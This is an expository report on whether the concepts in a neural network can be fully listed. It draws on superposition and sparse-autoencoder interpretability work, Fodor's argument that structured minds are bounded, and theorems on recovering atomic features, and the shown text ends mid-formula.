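# Can the concepts a neural network represents be exhaustively enumerated?

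## What it would mean to list every concept in a network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which a training process adjusts little by little until the outputs are right often enough. Engineers choose that process and the network's overall shape, but not what the network learns, and the finished weights are unlabeled. The field of interpretability looks inside trained networks to try to work out what they have learned. One of its more ambitious aims is to list everything a given network represents. Such a list might include Korean text, the tennis player Novak Djokovic and, of particular concern for safety, deceiving users.

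The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that any mind with internal structure is limited in the thoughts it can have. Even if the same holds for neural networks, it doesn't follow that anyone could list all of a network's concepts. Understanding why takes some knowledge of what goes on inside a network.

### Layers and activations

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), combines the numbers using its weights, applies a simple non-linear rule and outputs a new vector. A common rule, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector a layer produces for a particular input is called its activation. The weights are fixed once training ends, while the activation varies with the input.

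A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation at every layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. An activation is commonly a list of thousands of numbers, or geometrically, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

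The easiest inventory would have one entry for each number in a layer's activations. In many layers, researchers call these numbers neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but most in language models do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things, in a small language model. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even less suited to such an inventory, because its individual numbers have no special standing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the coordinates of such a space, reverse it in the weights that follow, and the network will behave identically. The units of representation therefore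 need not line up with the coordinates.

### Features, and the concepts they stand for

Researchers use the word "feature" for what they are trying to find, but they disagree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that they use the word for single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in a circuit, and attributes this to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis".

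Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. It could be any property that people understand, but a program that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed, and that ought to count. They settled, without much confidence, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It is also awkward for anyone listing a network's features, because what belongs on the list depends on what a different, larger network would do.

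This report uses "feature" more loosely, to mean a property of the input, or a step in the computation, that a network represents in its activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for two kinds of evidence that a part of activation space is a feature. Its activity should predict the presence of the concept, and changing it should change the network's behaviour in the way one would expect from the concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes a similar pair of conditions from the philosopher Freiesleben.

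In philosophy, a concept is a constituent of thought, such as DOG. Researchers who study neural networks use the word more loosely, for whatever they say a feature stands for. They usually decide this by looking at the inputs that activate the feature, but Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains why this can lead to mistakes. A set of examples determines at most which things fall under a concept, not what the concept means. For example, an image classifier that seems to recognise aeroplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and test photographs that contain no other shiny tubes won't reveal the difference. Räz adds that some internal states may match no human concept at all.

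An inventory lists features and gives each one a name, and a name can be wrong even when the feature is correctly identified. Completeness depends only on which features are listed, so an inventory could name all its features perfectly and still leave out half of what the network represents.

### Activations as sums of directions

The usual starting point for an inventory is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

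f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M = Σ zᵢ(x)aᵢ

Here x is the input and f(x) is its activation. Each aᵢ is a direction in activation space that stays the same for every input. Each zᵢ(x) is a number that measures the strength of feature i on input x, and M is the number of features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses separate names for three things that are often all called "features": the pattern in the input, the vector that encodes it, and the scalar that measures how strongly it is present.

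Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the formula with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The activation for that headline should contain a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for championship matches, one for events in England, one for decisive victories and perhaps a few more. The strengths for cats and algebraic geometry should be zero. The hypothesis only requires the last step, from strengths to activation, to be a plain sum. The earlier steps, from a string of letters to "tennis", may take a lot of non-linear computation.

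Some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from early word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector near "queen". Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that all of them do. They find good support for the weak version and a growing number of counterexamples to the strong one. A list of directions can be a complete inventory only if something close to the strong version is true, because the list would omit any concept that the network stores in another form.

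### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

A layer with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. If every feature needed its own such direction, the number of features, M, could not exceed d, and the list would be short. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, and point the three directions 120 degrees apart, like the emblem on a Mercedes:

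a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of the activation and a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. It is calculated by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. Each of these directions has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The activation is a₁, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference. They come from the overlap of the directions and correspond to nothing in the input. ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct values for all three features, even though the activation has only two dimensions.

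If features 1 and 2 are active together, the activation is a₁ + a₂ = (½, √3/2). The readout for each active feature is 1 from itself plus −0.5 from the other, or 0.5, and the readout for the third is −1. After the cut-off, only the two active features remain, at half their true strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active. Elhage and colleagues found that this triangle is the best arrangement when the three features are equally important and equally sparse, and that the only pattern the layer loses is all three active at once.

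Sparsity, meaning how few features are active on any one input, therefore determines whether the trick is worthwhile. If each of the three features is independently active half the time, two or more interfere on 57 per cent of the inputs where any are active. If each is active one time in a hundred, the figure falls to 1 per cent. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a small network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

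Larger spaces can fit many more features with little interference, since the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but they still fill up. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of toy network on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on an average input. In narrow layers, some features had vectors of ordinary length, and the rest had vectors that had shrunk almost to zero. Beyond a critical width, every feature had a direction, so a network can lack a feature simply because a layer is too narrow. The critical width grows roughly as E × log(n/E), where E is the average number of features active at once and n is the total number of features, so it depends much more on E than on n.

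All of this is proven for toy networks with features the experimenters made up. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. We would expect to see polysemantic neurons if it were true, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The network does better on average if the neuron fires for two of the features than if it fires for only one.

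### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

If features overlap in this way, researchers can't read them off the neurons and have to infer their directions from a large sample of activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. A latent is different from a feature because it belongs to the SAE and may not match anything in the network under study.

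An activation h goes first into the encoder, which scores it against every latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

W_enc holds one row of weights per latent, b is a fixed offset, and b_enc sets a separate threshold for each latent. ReLU turns every score below its threshold into zero. What comes out, z, is the sparse code. It may have tens of thousands of places, nearly all of them empty. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions dᵢ of the latents that fired:

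ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

This has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in the place of features. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Ideally the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives the training process no slope to follow, so researchers penalise the sum of the strengths instead. As a side effect, the SAE learns to produce strengths that are too low. A popular variant, Top-k, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores. Researchers also usually fix the length of every dᵢ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming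 any sparser, by shrinking all its codes and lengthening its directions to compensate.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the layer of interest. They collected 8 billion activations from that layer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on them. Some latents stop firing early in training and never start again. According to Barez and colleagues, these dead latents can make up 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead latents and reset them to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Finally, a person or another language model names each latent by looking through the inputs on which it fires most strongly and guessing what they have in common.

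The loss does not reward a latent for matching a feature of the network. In the triangle example, suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together. An SAE with three latents, one along each direction and each with its threshold at zero, gives the pair the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) and reconstructs an arrow of half the correct length, a squared error of 0.25. With a fourth latent along a₁ + a₂ and suitable thresholds, the SAE reconstructs the pair exactly with only one latent active. This lowers the loss but makes the SAE a worse inventory, because it now has four entries for three features.

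### Five claims that are easy to confuse

"We can list every concept in the network" may mean any of several things. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, drew some of the distinctions when they reserved the word "canonical" for a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic, and then asked about completeness and atomicity separately. For the question of exhaustive listing it helps to separate five claims, in order of strength:

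1. The class of concepts the network can represent is limited.
2. Every concept in the class is either a privileged unit or a combination of privileged units.
3. The number of units is finite.
4. Some procedure can find each unit.
5. Something can show that no unit is missing.

If Fodor's argument applies to networks at all, it supports the first. A dictionary that is complete, and that people could trust to be complete, requires the fifth.

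A limited class of concepts need not have privileged units. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents coloured shapes, in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Both cover the same nine possibilities. The first gives a shorter list and the second gives shorter descriptions, so even with a class this limited, the choice between them depends on which of these one wants.

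Extra assumptions can single out one dictionary. Peng and colleagues prove this for cases where the features are sparse enough and the inputs include every combination of features up to the sparsity limit, in varied strengths. No other dictionary can then describe every input exactly with fewer features at a time, and any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must use at least twice as many features on some input. The coloured shapes don't meet the condition on inputs, because none of them is both red and blue.

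There can be infinitely many privileged units. The prime numbers are privileged because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and there are infinitely many primes. A network that gave a separate direction to every shade between red and orange would, in theory, also have infinitely many privileged units. The size of a dictionary isn't evidence of whether the number of units is finite, because the researcher picks it before training begins. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries for the same layer whose sizes differed by up to a factor of 256.

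Listing every concept in a network can only sensibly mean listing the units, not everything that can be built from them. English, similarly, has a finite vocabulary from which speakers can form an unlimited number of sentences. If a network had a million features and used 50 at a time, there would be about 10²³⁵ possible combinations, a finite number but far too many to list.

Even if the number of units is finite, they may be hard to find. The most serious obstacle is that some features may never occur separately in the data. If features 1 and 2 of the triangle always occur together and at equal strength, the activations only ever contain the sum a₁ + a₂, and any two arrows with that sum fit the data equally well. Peng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that there are inputs on which one feature is active without the other. A feature that no input in the sample activates will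 not appear in the activations at all. Computation is another obstacle. Even if the true directions are known, working out exactly which few of them make up a given activation is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems of this kind. An SAE only approximates the answer. Bricken and colleagues preferred it partly for that reason, since a more powerful method might find features that the network itself cannot use.

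No one knows M in advance either, so the dictionary's size has to be guessed. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a dictionary with too few latents must either omit concepts or use one latent for several, while one with too many will contain latents that do nothing or duplicate each other.

The step from the fourth claim to the fifth is the easiest to miss. If we run a hundred computer programs side by side and watch them, we will eventually see every one that ever halts. This procedure finds every member of a finite set, the programs that halt. But watching the run can never show us that the programs still going will run forever. A method of finding features could similarly find every feature without ever showing us that it had finished.

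Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete, though Zhang and Wang use it as a stand-in for completeness. In the triangle, the two coordinate axes and their opposites reconstruct every possible activation with no error, using at most two entries at a time, yet they do not include all three features. A dictionary can also miss a very rare feature with barely any change in the average error. Zhang and Wang concede that nobody ever observes the full set of concepts for the open-ended representations of a language model, so there is nothing to check a dictionary against. Guo and colleagues could count exactly how many features their narrow networks had dropped because they had written the list of 10,000 features themselves.

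## Fodor's argument that a structured mind is limited in what it can think

There is a general argument for the weakest of the five claims, that the class of concepts is limited, but it was made about people. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher who held that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the head. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) argues that perception and language depend on modules, special-purpose systems with little access to the rest of what a person knows.

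If the mind is a collection of special-purpose devices, as these theories hold, there may be problems that none of the devices suits, and so truths that people will never reach. Fodor called this idea epistemic boundedness. At the start of the book he describes it as the thesis that there are "endogenously determined constraints" on the problems people can solve, and hence on what they can know. Endogenous constraints are those that come from the mind's own make-up. In the closing part he accepts the limit but denies that modules cause it, and holds that a mind without modules would be bounded too.

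### From structure to unthinkable thoughts

To entertain a belief is to have it in mind as something that might be true. Being bounded is therefore different from being ignorant or mistaken. A bounded mind has no way to frame certain hypotheses, so it never gets as far as testing them, and some of them may be true. Fodor's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that has beliefs has some internal structure.
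2. The structure of a mind constrains the hypotheses it can form.
3. A mind can entertain a belief only if it has access to the concepts that make up the belief.
4. The structure of a mind restricts the concepts it can ever have access to.
5. So there are thoughts that the mind cannot have.

The first two steps are hard to reject. Suppose someone sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 and has to guess the next. It is 8 if each number doubles the last and 7 if the gaps grow by one, and infinitely many other rules also fit. A learner with no prior preference among these rules would have no reason to pick one over another. Piattelli Palmarini (2019), in *Reflections on Piaget*, lists among the grounds for Fodor's views that nobody can learn from examples without severe prior constraints on which hypotheses to try.

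But a mind that prefers simple rules could still reach every complicated one eventually. The fourth step turns this preference into a limit, and Fodor supports it on the grounds that nobody has given an account of how concepts develop that doesn't rely on such restrictions. That is a reason to expect a limit, but it is hardly a proof, and Fodor himself says that his reflections are not conclusive.

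None of these steps depends on the mind being modular. A modular mind may use separate sets of concepts for different subjects, while a general-purpose intelligence uses the same set for all of them, but using one set for every subject doesn't make that set unlimited.

The limit Fodor has in mind is a lack of concepts, not a shortage of memory or time. Earlier in the book he discusses the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can repeat back only about seven unfamiliar, unrelated items after one hearing. People can get around that limit by writing the items down. Similarly, nobody can hold a sentence of ten thousand words in mind, but each part of it may be thinkable. More memory would not supply a missing concept, so a spider with unlimited memory would still have no thoughts about interest rates.

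Kukla (1993), in *Epistemic boundedness*, calls Fodor's kind of limit semantic, because the mind lacks the concepts to express a hypothesis. A mind without this limit could still face three others that Kukla describes. A limit is syntactic if the mind has the right concepts but cannot combine them, abductive if it can combine them but never hits on the right combination, and implementational if it does not have enough machinery.

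### Hume's nearly empty mind

Fodor's best example is the theory of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, which gives the mind hardly any structure. Hume's mind has sensations, ideas that are faint copies of sensations, an ability to combine those ideas, and a tendency for one idea to call up another when the two are alike or have often occurred together. It has no inborn beliefs and no faculties reserved for language or number. If being general-purpose were enough to make a mind unbounded, Hume's mind should be unbounded.

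The kind of mind Hume described is very limited in what it can think. If every idea is a copy of a sensation or a compound of such copies, nobody can think of anything that can't be built from those copies. When Hume could not trace a philosopher's term, such as "substance", back to any sensation, he therefore concluded that there was no idea behind the word. If ELECTRON can't be assembled out of colours, sounds and feels, people with this kind of mind can have no beliefs about electrons, however long they live and however well they reason.

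So taking structure away from a mind doesn't necessarily make it freer. Given this example, we can't simply assume that only people who believe in modules bear the burden of proof. But the example doesn't show that every possible mind is bounded, since someone might design a better one than Hume's.

### Whether an unthinkable thought makes sense

Some philosophers reject Fodor's argument because they think talk of thoughts no human could think is empty. Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that our only reason for taking a creature's noises to express beliefs is that we can translate many of them. Richard Rorty argued along similar lines. On this view, we could never have grounds to posit a whole realm of beliefs beyond our concepts, and the limit Fodor describes does not exclude any thoughts.

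Fodor answers by comparing people with other species. Everyone accepts that spiders cannot grasp some truths, and nobody would be impressed by a proof from first principles that the true science must be accessible to spiders. It is hard to see why people should be the only exception.

The comparison with the spider reverses our position, because we have the thoughts and the spider can't translate them. Davidson's point concerns the evidence an interpreter needs before attributing beliefs to someone else. A four-year-old listening to two physicists may lack that evidence for most of what they say, but the physicists are still discussing physics.

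### Why learning might not help

A more natural reply is that minds can learn new concepts. A child of two has no concept of a mortgage but may have one by forty. Fodor had already argued against this reply in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and he did so again that October in a debate at Royaumont in France, whose proceedings appeared in 1980. His opponent there was the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build more powerful systems of thought out of weaker ones, as repeated addition gives rise to multiplication.

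Fodor's premise is that learning a concept means forming hypotheses and testing them. In a typical experiment, a psychologist shows a learner a series of shapes and says which of them are "daxes", until the learner concludes that a dax is anything small or red. But to test that hypothesis, the learner must already be able to think SMALL OR RED. The learner discovers that the word "dax" goes with this concept. Fodor called this the fixation of belief, and denied that it gives anyone a new concept.

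Piattelli Palmarini, who organised the debate, sets out the general form of the argument. To learn a concept Q, the learner must at some point accept a statement such as "for every x, x is Q if and only if x is P", where P is something the learner can already express. If P only happens to pick out the same things as Q, the learner has not grasped what Q means, and if P means the same as Q, the learner already had Q. Either way, learning has added nothing to what the learner could express. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) compares this to a programming language, since no program written in Python will enable Python to express something it could not express before.

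This provides much of the support that the fourth step of the 1983 argument needs. If structure gives a mind its starting concepts, and learning only selects among things those concepts can already express, then learning cannot take the mind beyond the limit. Concepts need not all be present at birth, though. Fodor allowed that maturation, or even brain surgery, might give someone a concept without learning. The limit applies to what a creature can come to think by any means its constitution provides.

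Seymour Papert, an AI researcher who had worked with Piaget, offered a counterexample at Royaumont. He described a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, with blobs projected onto an artificial retina. Each detector measures only how the outline bends in its own small patch, and the machine adds up the measurements. The outlines of n blobs turn through a total of 2πn, so a total of 2π means the figure is in one piece. This works only for blobs without holes. The inner edge of a ring turns the opposite way and cancels the outer edge, so a ring beside a disc gives the same total as a disc alone. Anyone who searched the wiring for connectedness would find only angle detectors. Papert concluded that the concept was neither innate nor learned.

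Fodor and Chomsky replied that the machine did have the concept, because it applied the concept correctly and not by luck, even if it took a mathematician to notice. Papert agreed, but insisted that the machine had constructed the concept from local measurements. This disagreement matters less than it seems to for whether the machine's concepts are bounded, since a concept definable from its existing detectors was within its reach from the start. Papert's example is a bigger problem for listing the machine's concepts, because an inventory of its parts would omit a concept that all three agreed it had.

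### Learning something new within a fixed range

In 2008 Fodor went further and argued that people cannot learn even composite concepts such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer with the example of a dancer who has missed a class and works out a Scottish country dance by watching the others. She corrects her idea of the sequence at each viewing. On the last one she realises that a single move is missing and where it belongs. She then has all the evidence she needs, and only afterwards puts the whole sequence together in thought. Because the testing came before she had the concept, learning it was not circular. Margolis and Laurence add that people also learn concepts without testing anything. For example, someone who sees a black swan for the first time can form BLACK SWAN on the spot.

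This is a good answer to the claim that nobody learns concepts, but it doesn't address whether a structured mind is limited in what it can think. The dancer already had a concept for each move and for one move following another. Everything she ends up thinking could be expressed in the concepts she started with.

A learner could extend the range only by gaining a concept that is not a combination of old ones. Eric Margolis proposed a way to do this in 1998, and Rule and Piantadosi describe the version in Laurence and Margolis (2002), *Radical Concept Nativism*. It starts from Fodor's own theory of content, according to which DOG means what it does because dogs reliably bring it to mind. A child can therefore acquire DOG without a definition, by entering the right causal relation to dogs. When an animal has an unfamiliar shape, the child introduces a new mental symbol for it and assumes that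 animals of that kind share some hidden essence. These two habits help tie the symbol to dogs. Laurence and Margolis offer this as a sketch and regard the problem as open. Cain, in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, is more sceptical about whether people learn concepts of natural kinds.

The psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011) that children acquire systems of representation more powerful than those they started with, through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping. Her main example is number. In her account, a child first learns "one, two, three, four" as a list of words without meanings, then matches the first few to small sets of objects, and finally generalises the pattern to the rest of the list, which gives the child number concepts they could not represent before.

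Georges Rey replied in 2014 that the child must already have had the ability to express those concepts. On his view, bootstrapping increases the expressive power that a child can actually use, but not what the child's system could in principle express. Carey answered that having a concept in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty", because even the strongest opponents of innate ideas agree that people had the potential to think whatever they end up thinking.

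Carey is right that it is odd to call this possessing a concept. But boundedness is about potential, and it is informative to say what a creature has no potential to think. One of Carey's own examples illustrates the difference. Indigo buntings, which migrate at night, learn to navigate by watching the sky, and a bird raised under a false sky in a planetarium may be disoriented for life. Yet, as Rule and Piantadosi remark, probably no amount of information would make that learning mechanism produce a concept like CARBURETOR.

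The same question arises for any mechanism that is supposed to create new concepts. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures*, a 1986 reply to Fodor, uses a simple neural network to suggest that more powerful structures can emerge through self-organisation, without the learner combining old concepts. Fodor made a somewhat similar proposal in 2008. He suggested that a learner forms a rough stereotype, and the brain then settles on a nearby concept without reasoning, as a ball rolls into the nearest hollow. In both cases, the system's structure still influences which concepts it can acquire. But Fodor left open whether experience might reshape the hollows, in which case the limit might move over a lifetime.

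### Concepts borrowed from experts and instruments

In 2005, Matthew Rellihan published an objection to the fourth step. People acquire many concepts by deferring to experts or to scientific instruments. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still have thoughts about elms, because botanists can tell them apart. Nobody can see or feel radioactivity at ordinary levels, but a Geiger counter can detect it. Rellihan argues that if people can acquire concepts this way, their own make-up does not constrain which concepts are available to them, and there is no reason to think their minds are bounded.

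Fodor's theory of content makes this objection hard for him to dismiss. If a concept gets its meaning from what reliably causes it, the chain of causes can include a botanist or a Geiger counter. The objection also doesn't require an earlier expert who already has the concept. Rule and Piantadosi describe Daniel Weiskopf's proposal that people turn an indirect description, such as THE THING I HAD FOR LUNCH, into a direct concept, such as SANDWICH. The first person to see an unexplained needle move could start with WHATEVER IS MOVING THE NEEDLE and turn that description into a direct concept.

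This seriously weakens the tight limits on a mind like Hume's, but it probably does not remove every limit. To defer to an instrument, a creature must be able to treat a reading as a sign of something else, and that ability depends on its make-up. A spider beside a Geiger counter lacks it and so acquires no concept of radioactivity. Instruments also respond only to things that have effects, which numbers do not, so deference to instruments does little for mathematics. And a person who thinks of quarks only as whatever physicists are talking about can have beliefs about quarks without being able to form the hypotheses that would explain them. The limits that Kukla calls syntactic and abductive would remain even if every concept could be borrowed. Kukla also distinguishes the limits of individuals from those of societies, and deference may only replace the first with the second.

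### Minds that can compute anything

Rule and Piantadosi think both sides start from a mistaken view. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. Such systems can be very simple. Combinatory logic, for example, needs only two basic operations, S and K. Since people can learn these systems and reason about what they do, Rule and Piantadosi conclude that human minds are universal too. If concepts are computations, a person with unlimited memory and time could express any concept.

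This supports Fodor's claim that learning can't increase what a mind can express in principle, because there is nothing left to gain. But it undermines his claim that some thoughts are out of reach, at least for thoughts a computer could have. The argument's weak point is the premise that concepts are computations. On Fodor's theory of content, thinking about dogs requires a connection with dogs, which symbol manipulation alone can't supply. Similarly, someone who worked through another mind's program by hand might carry out the computation correctly without knowing what it was about.

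Real minds also have limited memory, and Rule and Piantadosi suggest that learning can extend what people can think by working around this limit. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't build a concept directly from six basic parts. But if it groups the parts into two sets of three and names each set, it can express the concept with two symbols. With names for groups of five, it can reach concepts with 25 parts, and with names for groups of those groups, 125. Fodor knew that such aids make a practical difference but thought it theoretically uninteresting, because his argument concerned what a mind could do with unlimited resources. When an actual mind can't think something, it may be hard to tell from outside whether more memory would help.

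### A limited class and a list of its members

Even if Fodor is right that the class of entertainable thoughts is limited, it may still be infinite. A language with two names, "Ann" and "Bob", one verb, "sleeps", and the phrase "thinks that" has two sentences of the shortest kind, such as "Bob sleeps", and four of the next, such as "Ann thinks that Bob sleeps". The next kind has eight, and so on without end, but none of these sentences means that it is raining. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor believed that human thought is likewise productive, meaning that there is no upper bound to the number of thoughts people can entertain.

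The sentences about Ann and Bob are easy to list in order of length because the words and rules are given in advance. Fodor's argument provides neither for the human mind. It implies that some thoughts are out of our reach without identifying the ones within reach, and nobody can give an example of an unreachable thought, because stating it would require having it. Someone listing the concepts of another mind, or of a trained network, would have a similar problem with any concepts they could not entertain themselves.

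For some limited classes, such as the computer programs that run forever, no procedure can list all the members and nothing else. But if Rule and Piantadosi are right about universal minds, a machine could list every concept by listing every program in order of length. The list would be the same for every universal mind, so it would reveal nothing about what any particular one thinks. It would also be full of duplicates, because no general method can determine whether two programs do the same thing.

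A list of basic concepts might be shorter, but its length depends on what counts as basic. In 1981 Fodor argued that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are primitive, because attempts to define them in simpler terms have failed. According to Rule and Piantadosi, this would make primitive the concepts behind nearly all of the more than 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary, along with those behind most words not yet coined. They propose instead that concepts are built from much simpler computations that are not themselves concepts. In combinatory logic, a complete list of the basic parts has two entries, S and K, but learning them would not teach someone anything about dogs or mortgages.

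Having a concept may be a matter of degree. Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring it by how much of the information needed to specify the concept is already in the mind rather than supplied from outside. They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply nearly all of that information, but with nineteen unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter, the typist supplies only the order, about 57 bits. Both machines can produce the book, so it would appear on a list of what each can produce. A list of what each already contains would need a cutoff somewhere between the two, and Fodor's argument doesn't determine where.

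## The case that one finite list exists and can be recovered

Fodor's argument leaves open whether the concepts a mind can have are built from basic units. Peng and colleagues argue mathematically that a neural network's concepts are built from such units, which they call atomic features, or atoms. If their theory is right, the atoms are privileged, there are finitely many, and training a dictionary can find at least the common ones.

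The theorems depend on an unproved assumption about how networks represent things. The researchers proved restricted versions of the theorems by hand, used AI to prove the full versions, and published proofs that have been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. So the mathematics is sound, and the doubts are about whether real networks meet its conditions.

### A strict form of the linear hypothesis

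The postulate is that, for every input x, the activation exactly equals Σ zᵢ(x)aᵢ, the sum of the feature directions aᵢ scaled by their strengths zᵢ(x). No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero on any one input. Peng and colleagues call K the description length and M, the total number of features, the dictionary size.

The directions must also be distinct enough for someone to work out the strengths from the activation alone. Any combination of up to 2K directions, with positive or negative strengths v, must have length at least γ‖v‖, for some fixed γ above zero. Suppose two codes, each with at most K active features, gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K directions with length zero. Under the condition above, every strength in that combination must be zero, so the two codes are identical. The three directions at 120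 degrees meet the condition when K is 1 but not when K is 2, because all three at equal strength cancel out.

The number of features, M, can still be far larger than the number of dimensions, d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites classical results on compressed sensing, the reconstruction of sparse signals from few measurements. These results show that if K features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to K × log(M/K) is enough. For a million features with 128 active at a time, that expression comes to about 1,150, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The larger of the two models that Peng and colleagues study has 4,096 dimensions. Reading each feature's strength linearly, as the first step of a later layer would, takes more dimensions than an unrestricted decoder needs, but Garg and colleagues find that the number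 of features can even then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Why a shorter list needs longer descriptions

Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly. It also requires a condition called richness, which means that every set of K features must occur together, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the cases. If K is 2, for instance, tennis and England must appear together in infinitely many ratios.

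Given richness, no rival dictionary can have a description length below K. A rival with the same size and description length is the same dictionary in a different order. A rival with fewer entries must use at least 2K of them on some input. A larger rival is still possible, for example by adding entries that no input uses.

For example, a list might contain three directions in a plane, one pointing right, one pointing up and one along the diagonal between them, with only one active at a time. Deleting the diagonal shortens the list by one entry but doubles the number of entries needed for each input on the diagonal, from one to two.

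Peng and colleagues give a more everyday example. Someone who looks out of the window each morning at a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word as long as the two always appear together. But to describe a tree in a field, they need a second word, "nosidewalk", and have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They now have two words to learn, the same number as with "tree" and "sidewalk", but need both to describe a tree on its own.

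The proof compares whole planes and spaces, since the individual entries in a rival list could point anywhere. Suppose K is 2. Mixtures of tennis and Djokovic then fill part of a plane, and because of richness, the rival cannot cover that part with a finite number of thinner slices. If the rival also uses only two entries per input, two of its entries must therefore span exactly that plane. The same holds for tennis and Nadal. The two planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the rival must have an entry there too. For smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues use Hall's theorem, which gives the conditions under which each member of one group can be matched with a different member of another. If a rival used fewer than 2K entries on every input, each atom could be matched with a different entry, so the rival would not be smaller.

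Removing many entries raises the number needed on some input by much more. For almost every choice of directions, a rival list with M′ entries, where M′ is still above d, needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them on some input. With 3,072 dimensions and a tenth of the entries removed, that is more than 300, however small K was.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

No trained SAE describes every activation exactly, and researchers don't know M. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, therefore deals with a dictionary of only m entries that approximates the activations on some collection of inputs. An atom's prevalence, p, is the share of those inputs on which it is active. Rank the atoms from most to least prevalent, and let T(m) be the total prevalence of all the atoms beyond the m-th. If the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible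 for its size, it recovers every atom i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

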